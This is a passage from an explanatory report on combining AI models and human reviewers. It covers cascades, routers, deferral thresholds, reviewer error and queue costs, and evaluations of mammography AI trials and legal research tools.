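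Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without reference answers. The tester asks each model about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

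In a majority vote among three models, two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 combinations of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the best of the three on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones. Voting did better among models of similar accuracy, where mixing different models beat asking the best one repeatedly by an average of 2.7 points.

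### Routing by knowledge and routing by stakes

A router picks a model before either has answered, so it needs only one model call per question. If Fable and Argon overlap, a perfect router would give 79 correct answers and only 2.2 wrong ones. It would send Argon the 9.8 questions that Fable gets wrong and Argon declines, leaving them unanswered. To do this, however, the router would have to predict which questions Fable will get wrong, and Fable itself evidently can't do that well enough.

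Chen's results show how hard it is to pick the right model for each question. On an easier mix of questions, a perfect router over 15 models would have been 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Chen trained three routers on the text of the questions. On new questions, one reached 90.6% against 90.1% for the best single model, a gain that chance could explain, and the other two did worse than the single model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a short description of each model's strengths and had it act as a router, but it picked the same model for every question. According to Chen, the likely reason is that there is little information in a question's wording about which model will be right when the leading ones disagree.

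A router that looks at the cost of an error has an easier job. In the earlier example with unequal costs, one question in ten was serious, with a penalty of 21, and the rest had a penalty of 1. With errors spread evenly, Fable alone scored 43 and Argon alone 41.7. If a router sends the serious questions to Argon and the others to Fable, the score is

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × (48.3 − 21 × 2.2) = 60.5.

This is nearly as good as the cascade is when the models' results are independent, and it works even if their results overlap completely. The router only has to tell serious questions from ordinary ones, which a simple rule can often do, for example by sending every question about a drug dose to the cautious model.

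Routing by subject can work the same way. In the earlier example of tax and employment questions, the break-even penalty was 9 for tax and 1.5 for employment. The two models tied overall for a firm with a penalty of 3 and equal numbers of each kind of question. Using the more accurate model for tax and the cautious one for employment would score 12 points more per hundred questions than using either model alone. These gains depend on differences the buyer can measure for whole groups of questions, so the router doesn't have to predict individual answers.

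### When low confidence is a good reason to pass a case on

Argon decides for itself which questions to decline. In many cascades the first model answers everything, and the deployer passes on the answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that the first and second model get a case right, and c is the price of calling the second model, measured in errors, the case should move on when

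q₂ − q₁ > c.

Suppose c is 0.05. If the first model has a 60% chance of being right on a case and the second has an 85% chance, the case should go to the second model. A case on which both have a 40% chance should not, even though the first model is less confident about it than about the 60% case. A confidence threshold that sends on the 60% case would also send on the 40% case, because it depends only on q₁.

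The threshold works as well as the best rule if q₁ and q₁ − q₂ rank the cases in the same order, as they do, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where a threshold can do badly. The second model may be a specialist, and the first may send it cases outside its field. Some cases may have unreliable reference answers, so no model can do well on them. And the cases may have changed since the deployer set the threshold, making the confidence scores a poor guide. The researchers suggest training a small additional model to predict the difference between the two models, which helped in all three situations.

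A cascade also needs a good confidence signal. Chen built one that asked the small GPT-5-nano each question several times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed. On new questions, it was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing between the models at random at the same cost. When Chen gradually replaced the signal with noise, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. These results show that the cascade was a good use of its budget, but not that it was more accurate than sending every question to Opus.

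If both models have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, neither should answer. In most cascades, though, only the last model can abstain, so the deployer pays for a second call before the system abstains. Zellinger and colleagues tested early abstention, which avoids this by letting the first model end the process. It reduced costs and errors but slightly increased abstention. Early abstention is more attractive when the models tend to fail on the same questions, because the first model's low confidence then suggests that the second will also get the question wrong. But it requires access to the cascade's internal logic, so a buyer can't add it to a finished product that returns only a final answer.

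*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck et al., 2024) combines routers and cascades. According to a survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), this cascade routing picks the most promising model at each step instead of following a fixed order, so it can skip a model or try a larger one earlier. It outperformed both routing and cascading alone. Its success depended most on how well the system estimated the quality of each model's answers, which is also the weak point of the simpler designs.

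### A test where passing cases on barely helped

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) tested a cascade of two models and registered the analysis before running it. The task was to read a report of a medical trial and decide whether a treatment had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The first model, which had 4 billion parameters and was specially trained for this task, was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions. The second, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, had no such training and was right on 87.5%.

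Li passed the small model's least confident answers to Gemma and measured the accuracy of the pair.

| Share passed to Gemma | Least confident first | Chosen at random | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.3% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 95.7% |

Passing 10% of cases to Gemma produced 8 more correct answers out of 1,218. Li calculated no interval for that difference and doesn't claim an improvement. In an earlier test, a sister model trained on more articles was right on 94.1% of cases by itself, but on 92.9% when it passed 10% to Gemma. Because of that earlier result, Li released the small model without deferral to Gemma.

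At 30% and 50%, passing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma was worse than passing on the same number at random, because the questions that were hard for the small model were hard for Gemma too. In Li's figures, the small model was right on 74% of its 243 least confident answers, while Gemma was right on only 69% of those questions and 92% of the remaining 975. A threshold is sure to work when Gemma's reliability is constant, but it was far from constant here.

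The joint outcomes confirm it.

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,029 | 100 | 1,129 |
| Small model wrong | 37 | 52 | 89 |
| Total | 1,066 | 152 | 1,218 |

If the two models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 11 questions instead of 52. The correlation between their errors is 0.39, the same as the average in Kohli's panel. Even a perfect rule for deciding which questions to pass on could have gained only the 37 that Gemma alone got right. Li also tried a rule trained to predict which cases to pass on, similar to the one Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed, and detected no difference from the simple threshold. There are few useful cases for training such a rule.

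If abstaining is allowed, leaving the 243 questions unanswered may be better than sending them to Gemma, which got 167 right and 76 wrong. By the break-even rule, Gemma's answers are worth having only if the penalty is below about 2.2. Withholding all 243 would leave 25 errors among 975 answers, or 2.6%.

Li's result doesn't establish how Argon and Fable would perform together, because in that pair the second model is the more accurate one. But a buyer who knew only that Gemma was eight times larger might well have built Li's cascade and lost accuracy.

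### Fable's built-in fallback

Fable 5.2 already comes with a commercial router, but it handles policy refusals rather than gaps in knowledge. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated safety checks examine every request, including any files and search results the model reads. Blocked requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced AI models can go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking can go to Claude Opus 4.8. If someone tries to extract the model's private reasoning, no other model takes over and the user gets no answer.

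The switch is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who use the API have to turn it on, and can then accept Anthropic's choice of substitute or name up to three models themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted substitutes for Fable 5 and 5.1, so a deployer who wants to include Argon has to build that part separately.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a safety check can trigger the switch. An overloaded server doesn't trigger it, and neither does an "I don't know" from Fable, so the fallback can't replace a cascade for difficult questions. Unlike a router that looks only at the question, the fallback can also start after Fable has written part of an answer.

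For about an hour after a flagged question causes a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation to the substitute without trying Fable. These answers lack the marker that shows where a switch happened, but each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it. A deployer who wants to know how often users get Fable should record that name for every answer.

The fallback also affects the scores used to choose Fable. When Fable 5 launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The December results for Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were also measured with the default fallback. The 79 correct and 12 wrong answers in the cascade calculation therefore already combine results from more than one model, and an API customer who leaves the fallback off should expect fewer answers.

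### Running costs, delay and upkeep

A cascade can be worthwhile even if it gives the same results as Fable alone. With Argon in front, Fable receives only about half the questions. At its maximum reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to start answering, so the cascade saves an average of about 117 seconds per question, minus Argon's own response time. If each minute of delay costs $1, that saving is worth up to $1.95 per question. The saving is uneven, because about half of users get an answer from Argon alone and the others wait for both models.

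The veto costs about the same to run as the cascade. Fable has to check only the 50.5% of questions that Argon answers, because the rest go unanswered. If speed matters more than cost, the deployer can send every question to both models at once and wait for the slower one. A router runs only one model per question, and reading the question to choose that model adds very little cost if the rule is based on subject or seriousness.

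In Li's test, a thousand questions cost $0.30 in computing time with the small model and $2.44 with Gemma. Passing 10% of them on to Gemma would have raised the cost to $0.54, a trivial increase compared with the harm a wrong reading of a medical trial could do. The better reason not to pass them on was that the benefit was doubtful.

Switching models during a long conversation costs extra. Vendors store the processed text of a conversation so that the model needn't read it all again, but Anthropic notes that each model has its own store, so the second model has to build one from the beginning. Anthropic refunds the extra cost when a safety check causes the switch, but deployers pay it when their own cascade does.

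Upkeep is usually the larger burden. Each time either vendor releases a new version, the joint outcomes can change, even if both models' published scores improve. If a new version of Fable improves mainly on questions Argon already answered correctly, the cascade's advantage over Fable shrinks. The deployer therefore has to repeat the joint test after each release and perhaps change the order of the models or drop one. Confidential questions also go to two companies instead of one, and a failure at either can interrupt the service. A veto can't give any answers if one model is unavailable, whereas a cascade can still give Argon's answers when Fable is down.

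One model is enough when the other adds little in the joint test. Chen's ceiling, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, is a quick first check because no cascade, vote or router can exceed it. In the firm's test, the ceiling was 92%, and A alone answered 90% correctly. The ceiling covers only correct answers, so a buyer who cares about errors should also check how many of A's errors B would have avoided by abstaining.

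Whether a cascade is worth building also depends on the number of cases. If the firm's cascade saves €0.15 per case and costs €10,000 a year to build and maintain, it pays for itself only above about 67,000 cases a year. A firm with fewer cases should choose one model, or use a simple rule that sends its few serious questions to the cautious model.

A strict limit on errors can also rule out a combination. If a buyer can accept at most 5 wrong answers per hundred, Argon qualifies on its own, but a cascade of Argon and Fable would give about 8 wrong answers if the two models' results are independent and 12 if they overlap. The buyer can keep Argon, with or without a veto, but would need another way to handle the questions it declines.

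## What happens to the cases that are passed to people?

People get some of the deferred cases wrong. In the earlier examples, the clerk and the pharmacist were always right, so a deferral cost only their fee. With real reviewers, each deferral also carries a risk of error, and a model that defers half its questions runs that risk five times as often as one that defers a tenth.

### The reviewer's errors as part of the cost

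Let r be the cost of having a person review a case, and h the share of deferred cases that the reviewer gets wrong. If a reviewer's error costs as much as a model's, a deferral costs

D = r + hE

on average. The earlier formula for users who turn to another source then gives a confidence threshold of t = 1 − r/E − h.

Suppose an error costs €100 and a review costs €5. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of deferred cases, a deferral costs €15 on average and the threshold is 85%. If they are wrong on 30%, it costs €35 and the threshold is 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon break even at a threshold of about 76% on AA-Omniscience, so this rise in reviewer errors changes the better choice from Argon to Fable.

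| Per 100 questions | h = 10% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with Fable 5.2 | €1,335 | €1,515 |
| Cost with Argon | €963 | €1,953 |
| Cost with no model | €1,500 | €3,500 |
| Final errors with Fable 5.2, reviewers' included | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| Final errors with Argon, reviewers' included | 7.2 | 17.1 |

At these prices, Argon stops being the better choice when h reaches about 19%. Above about 24%, it also leads to more wrong answers in total, because its reviewers make more errors than it avoids by abstaining, so it wouldn't be the better choice even if review were free.

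Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use the same cost formula in a benchmark of 15 datasets, on matters such as loan defaults, card fraud and failing truck parts. For each case, their method lists the labels it can't rule out at a chosen error level. If the list doesn't contain exactly one label, the case goes to a person. They set the cost of a missed case at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. Deferral then cost 0.313 per case on average, against 0.510 for a threshold that accounts for the costs but never defers. The saving lasted only while reviewers were wrong on fewer than 18% of cases. (That this is close to the 19% above is a coincidence, since both figures depend on the prices.)

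The size of the saving is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives the automatic baseline a cost of 0.340. Its break-even calculation is more useful. The calculation divides the cost of the errors that deferral avoids by the share of cases deferred, which gives the most one should pay for a review by someone who makes no mistakes. In the benchmark, this limit rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case rose from 5 to 50.

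### Why reviewers do worse on deferred cases

A reviewer's overall error rate usually understates h, because models tend to defer hard cases, many of which people also find hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this using the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their system deferred about 1% of the photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of those it kept, and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

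People found the deferred pictures hard too. On the broader set used to tune the system, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time. When 198 other people judged 80 deferred pictures, they were right on 58.4% of those that came with no information about the model. That drop overstates the effect of deferral, because these were different people and the researchers had picked the 80 so that the model was wrong on half. But even within the 80, people did worse on the pictures the model had got wrong. When they didn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the others, which is no better than chance.

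The value of h therefore depends on the model as well as the reviewer. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of all questions, and Fable answers every question that Argon answers. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Which models answer | Questions per 100 | Reviewers wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50.5 | 4% |
| Only Fable 5.2 | 40.5 | 13% |
| Neither | 9 | 30% |

Here h is 30% for Fable and 16% for Argon. People receive the 9 questions in the bottom row whichever model the buyer picks, so the choice depends on how often reviewers are wrong on the 40.5 questions that only Fable answers, rather than on either value of h. At the prices above, Argon is better if that error rate is below 19%. A buyer can measure it by giving reviewers a sample of the questions that one model answers and the other doesn't.

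### When there are too few reviewers

Of 10,000 cases a month, Fable leaves about 900 unanswered and Argon about 4,950. If the reviewers can handle 2,000 a month, they have time to spare with Fable, but with Argon the backlog grows by 2,950 cases a month and passes 35,000 within a year.

Singh and colleagues treat the review desk as a queue, which keeps growing unless cases arrive more slowly than the staff can finish them. Delays become serious well before arrivals reach that limit. In the simplest queue, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average time to an answer is the handling time divided by the share of the day the reviewer is free. If the reviewer is busy 45% of the time, an answer takes an average of 1.8 times the handling time, and at 90% it takes ten times the handling time.

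The office can use its 2,000 reviews in several ways. The table uses the same costs of €100 and €5, an h of 10% for all cases, and the earlier assumption that the two models' results overlap completely.

| Per 10,000 cases | Model errors | Reviewed | Left with nobody | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, then people | 1,200 | 900 | 0 | €133,500 |
| Argon, then people | 220 | 2,000 | 2,950 | €52,000 plus the cost of the 2,950 |
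| Argon, then Fable 5.2, then people | 934 | 2,000 | 0 | €123,400 |
| Argon, with enough reviewers | 220 | 4,950 | 0 | €96,250 |

Argon alone is still cheaper than Fable alone if each case that nobody handles costs less than about €28. An unanswered question about opening hours may cost less than that, but an unanswered question about a drug dose is unlikely to.

In the third arrangement, people take the 900 cases that neither model answers, plus 1,100 of the 4,050 that only Fable answers. Fable is wrong on 24% of those 4,050 but on only about 4% of the cases Argon also answers, so Argon's abstentions show which of Fable's answers most need a review. If the office picked 1,100 of Fable's answers at random, the reviews would cost more than the errors they prevented. When the office uses Argon's abstentions to choose, each further review saves about €9, so the office should hire more reviewers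 as long as a review costs less than about €14.

The staff might instead try to review all 4,950 cases by spending 40% of the usual time on each. Each review would then cost only €2, but if rushing raised their error rate above about 20%, using Fable alone would be cheaper. Singh and colleagues warn that their own model leaves out this effect, since it keeps the reviewer's error rate constant however many cases arrive.

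### Training the hand-off around the reviewer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that take into account what the reviewer is good at, which an ordinary confidence threshold does not. Bondi and colleagues trace it to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who proposed passing selected cases to a person to make decisions more accurate and fairer, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who devised a way to train one model both to predict and to defer. With enough data, Mozannar and Sontag's training objective leads to the best possible choice of which cases to hand off.

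The best rule for passing cases to a person is the one Jitkrittum and colleagues derived for cascades, with the person in place of the second model. Suppose the reviewer is a contract lawyer who is right on 95% of contract questions and 60% of tax questions. At the prices above, the threshold is 90% for contract questions and 55% for tax questions, so a model that is 70% likely to be right on either kind should defer the contract question and answer the tax question.

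To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases that include the reviewers' own answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists other conditions the theory assumes, including that reviewers keep behaving as they did in the training data and are available when needed. A firm with high staff turnover meets neither of these two conditions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with changing reviewers.

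No hand-off rule can make up for having to send many cases to a weak reviewer. In one image-recognition test in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the model alone was right on about 68% of images, and the expert was considerably less accurate. When the system had to defer half the images, their combined accuracy fell to between 54% and 61%, depending on the rule. Deferring fewer images would have preserved more accuracy than using a better rule did.

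Handing over the whole case may also waste information the model has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the model have different information, and the best predictor that uses both sets is more accurate than any system that picks one of them to decide. In practice, a model that can't give a safe dose because it lacks the patient's weight might do better to request the weight from the nurse than to pass the question to a pharmacist.

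### From stored mammograms to trials with patients

Google DeepMind (2023) applied the idea to medical images with CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. It learns from the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, and doesn't need the images themselves. On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the standard procedure of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms with three of the five commercial models tested.

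These results came from stored cases on which clinicians had already given their opinions, and Google DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical. None of the clinicians knew that a model had deferred to them, so the results can't show how people react when that happens.

Trials with patients have followed. In a Spanish trial, 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI declared low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, reports that this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests, so a recalled woman was about as likely as before to have cancer. Every examination also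 went through standard double reading, so the trial could reveal cancers that the AI cleared and the radiologists found, but not those that both missed at the time.

Sweden's MASAI trial gave the AI less authority. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist did too. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations were read by only one radiologist. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, with the same false-alarm rate and 44.3% less reading work. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the full results also show fewer aggressive and advanced cancers. This reduction matters more than the detection rate, because finding more cancers helps patients only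 if some of the extra ones would have become dangerous.

Both designs depart from European guidelines, which recommend two radiologists for each mammogram. The trials suggest that an AI can safely take over part of a screening workload, but *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that the gains depend on the tool and how it is used in the screening process. The AI in these trials read one kind of image and gave a risk score. A buyer of a language model that answers open questions can use the Spanish trial's design, in which people keep handling every case while the new system runs alongside, but can't assume the same results.

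### Finding the cheapest review policy that is reliable enough

Some buyers find it easier to say how reliable the whole system must be than to price an error. READY, a method from the company Scale AI, starts from such a target. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, define reliability as the share of cases that the model and its reviewers together get right. If the model's answers stand on a share k of cases and are right on a share p of those, reliability is

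kp + (1 − k)(1 − h).

If reviewers are wrong on 10% of deferred questions, this comes to 93% for Argon on AA-Omniscience and 87% for Fable 5.2. A target of 90% would therefore rule out Fable 5.2, and if reviewers were wrong on 30% of deferred questions, it would rule out both models.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. One type of audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence. On half the cases, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest verdicts to a reviewer while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then applied that threshold to the other half. A system passed only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability reached the target, which was 76% for the comparison below.

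| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 60% | 68% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Passes if reviewers are wrong on at most | 19.5% | 32.3% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs people to review a third more cases because its confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones less well. Part of such a gap can be accidental, since each system has only as many possible thresholds as distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values and could reach the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore prefer to compare review rates over a range of targets.

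The split into two halves was also useful. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2% on the second half, just above the target, but it failed because its lower limit of 72.5% was below the target.

The weak point of this test is that nobody reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, but acknowledge that these cases may be harder than the rest. The last row of the table is therefore more informative than the review rates. If reviewers were wrong on 25% of deferred audits, Sonnet 5 would still pass and GPT-5.4 would not. GPT-5.6 Luna, another system that passed, would fail if reviewers were wrong on more than 11%.

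### Telling people that the model has deferred

Calculations like these assume that reviewers work the same way with or without an AI, but experiments show that the message attached to a deferred case can change how well people handle it.

In the Serengeti experiment, the system had deferred all 80 pictures, but the message shown with them varied. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. When the model was wrong, showing people only its prediction lowered their accuracy to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% for the other messages. People relied on the model most when they were unsure themselves, as they usually are with deferred cases.

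A later experiment with doctors and other clinicians was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, which the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message.

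| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. When the AI withheld a prediction about a condition, clinicians seem to have taken this as a hint that the patient didn't have it, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that it meant no such thing. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the withheld ones, which could explain why the Serengeti experiment, with a single question per picture, found no such harm.

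A missed treatment may well be worse for a hospital than an unneeded one, and Jabbour and colleagues argue that it is here. If so, the reviewers' errors are worse on average than before, and hE rises even if h stays the same. Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, so the cause is uncertain.

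Together, the two experiments support telling reviewers that the model has deferred, hiding its guess, and training staff to treat each deferred case as an open question. They also mean that h has to be measured in the actual workflow. A hospital that tested its clinicians working alone would have estimated h at 38%, but it was 45% when they saw the deferral message.

The mix of deferred cases matters too. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral rules send people a disproportionate share of rare cases, which the model has had little chance to learn. When three such rules deferred 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class.

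To see how an uneven mix affects people, the researchers had 226 volunteers sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Volunteers who got an even mix were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies, while those whose pictures were 90% smooth were right on only 62%. The same happened with galaxies that weren't smooth, so people did worse on whichever type they saw most. They probably expected a more even mix, so after a long run of identical answers they doubted themselves and switched when they shouldn't have. The volunteers were amateurs who got no feedback, and an experienced radiologist may be less affected. Even so, telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven takes little effort.

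### Rare errors among confident answers

Many organisations also ask staff to check the answers the model does give. These checks have limits, as the accuracy of the clinicians who saw wrong predictions fell from 62% to 50%. A careful model may also make staff less careful, because they may stop looking for errors if nearly every answer is right.

Pesenti and colleagues summarise earlier research on this prevalence effect. When a target appears in no more than about 10% of items, people miss it more often and give up searching sooner. Researchers have found the effect in laboratories, in simulations with trained airport screeners, and in breast screening. In the galaxy experiment, people instead made more mistakes on the common type, but sorting every picture into one of two types is a different task from searching for something rare.

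About 4% of Argon's answers on AA-Omniscience are wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable's. Only Argon's errors are rare enough to fall within the 10% range, so staff might catch a smaller share of them. The effect would have to be very large to cancel Argon's advantage. If staff caught 90% of Fable's 12 errors per hundred questions, 1.2 would get through. For 1.2 of Argon's 2.2 errors to get through, staff would have to catch fewer than half of them.

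The studies of rare targets used images, and checking a written answer may be easier or harder. A deployer can find out by planting wrong answers at different rates, as the hospital could with wrong doses, and comparing the share that staff catch at each rate. Deferral may also help staff stay vigilant. If the AI in the Spanish trial cleared two thirds of the mammograms and hardly any of the cancers, then cancers were about three times as common in the mammograms the radiologists read as in the full set, which should have helped the radiologists stay alert for them.

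## What should a buyer test and put in the contract?

Buyers should test each product on their own questions, calculate how much the results would cost them, and make acceptance and payment depend on that figure. Marketing claims are a poor substitute for this testing. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free" legal citations for its research tool, but when researchers tested it, about one response in six was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

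### Four legal research tools on the same questions

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for a buyer's own test. It put 202 questions about US law to three commercial tools and GPT-4 in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes before they answer. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. GPT-4 had no documents to search.

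The questions covered general legal research (80), points that vary by place or date (70), simple facts such as who wrote an opinion (30) and false premises (22). The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. They graded every response by hand, and another grader who had only the written rules agreed with them on 85% of 48 sampled responses.

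They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. A response was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point, or gave a correct answer without a citation. In the table, hallucinated responses make up the wrong share and incomplete ones make up the unanswered share.

| | Accurate (c) | Hallucinated (w) | Incomplete (a) | Share of answers that are right |
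|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 64.9% | 16.8% | 18.3% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 43.1% | 8.4% | 53% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42.1% | 32.7% | 25.2% | 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19.8% | 16.8% | 63.4% | 54% |

Lexis+ AI gave the most accurate answers, and no other tool hallucinated less, so it was the best of the four at every error penalty. Above a penalty of about 3.9, using no tool was better. Because the test had only 202 questions, that threshold could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 5.9.

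For a firm that couldn't get Lexis+ AI, the best choice depended on the penalty. GPT-4 was best up to about 0.6, Westlaw was best from there to about 1.3, and using no tool was best above that. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated half as often as Westlaw but was never the best choice, because it answered so few questions and got nearly half of those wrong.

The break-even of 0.6 depends on the prompt. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess more.

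The first version of the study included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company objected, saying Westlaw's tool was the right one for such questions. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests from the researchers for access to that tool. It then granted access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

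The objection had some merit. On the 80 general research questions, Ask Practical Law AI gave 27 accurate answers and 11 hallucinated ones, while Westlaw gave 36 and 27. For a firm that asks mainly such questions, Ask Practical Law AI was better than Westlaw at penalties above about 0.6, and better than no tool at penalties up to about 2.5.

### Later tests of legal tools

All these products have changed since. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions. But it also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Of its 2,203 entries, 1,264 dated from 2026.

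In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues compared newer Westlaw and Lexis tools that survey the law of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a certain programme, and checked the answers against a list compiled by government lawyers. Lexis+ AI was right on 64% and Westlaw on 58%.

Those figures don't show that the two tools make opposite kinds of error. Westlaw reported 596 laws that weren't on the government's list but missed only 9% of the laws that were. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 laws that weren't on the list but missed 71% of those that were. Westlaw is therefore the better choice for a buyer who considers a missed law more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison was a little unfair to Westlaw, because its tool accepted only 300 characters and the researchers had to cut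 from its input the background they gave Lexis+ AI.

The Lexis+ AI survey lists the states that have a given law, so a lawyer will read a missing state as a "no" even if the tool found nothing about that state. A buyer should require such a tool to also list the states where it couldn't determine whether the law exists.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on 200 research questions from law firms. When the products responded, their accuracy ranged only from 78% to 81%. The overall score, which gave accuracy half the weight and divided the rest between sources and presentation, was 74% to 78% for the products and 69% for lawyers who worked without generative AI.

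A buyer can't tell from that score what share of questions was answered correctly, answered wrongly or left unanswered. On eight questions, ChatGPT said it couldn't find the right documents, but it often answered from memory anyway and earned partial credit. The market leaders were also missing from the published results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

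### What to ask each vendor for

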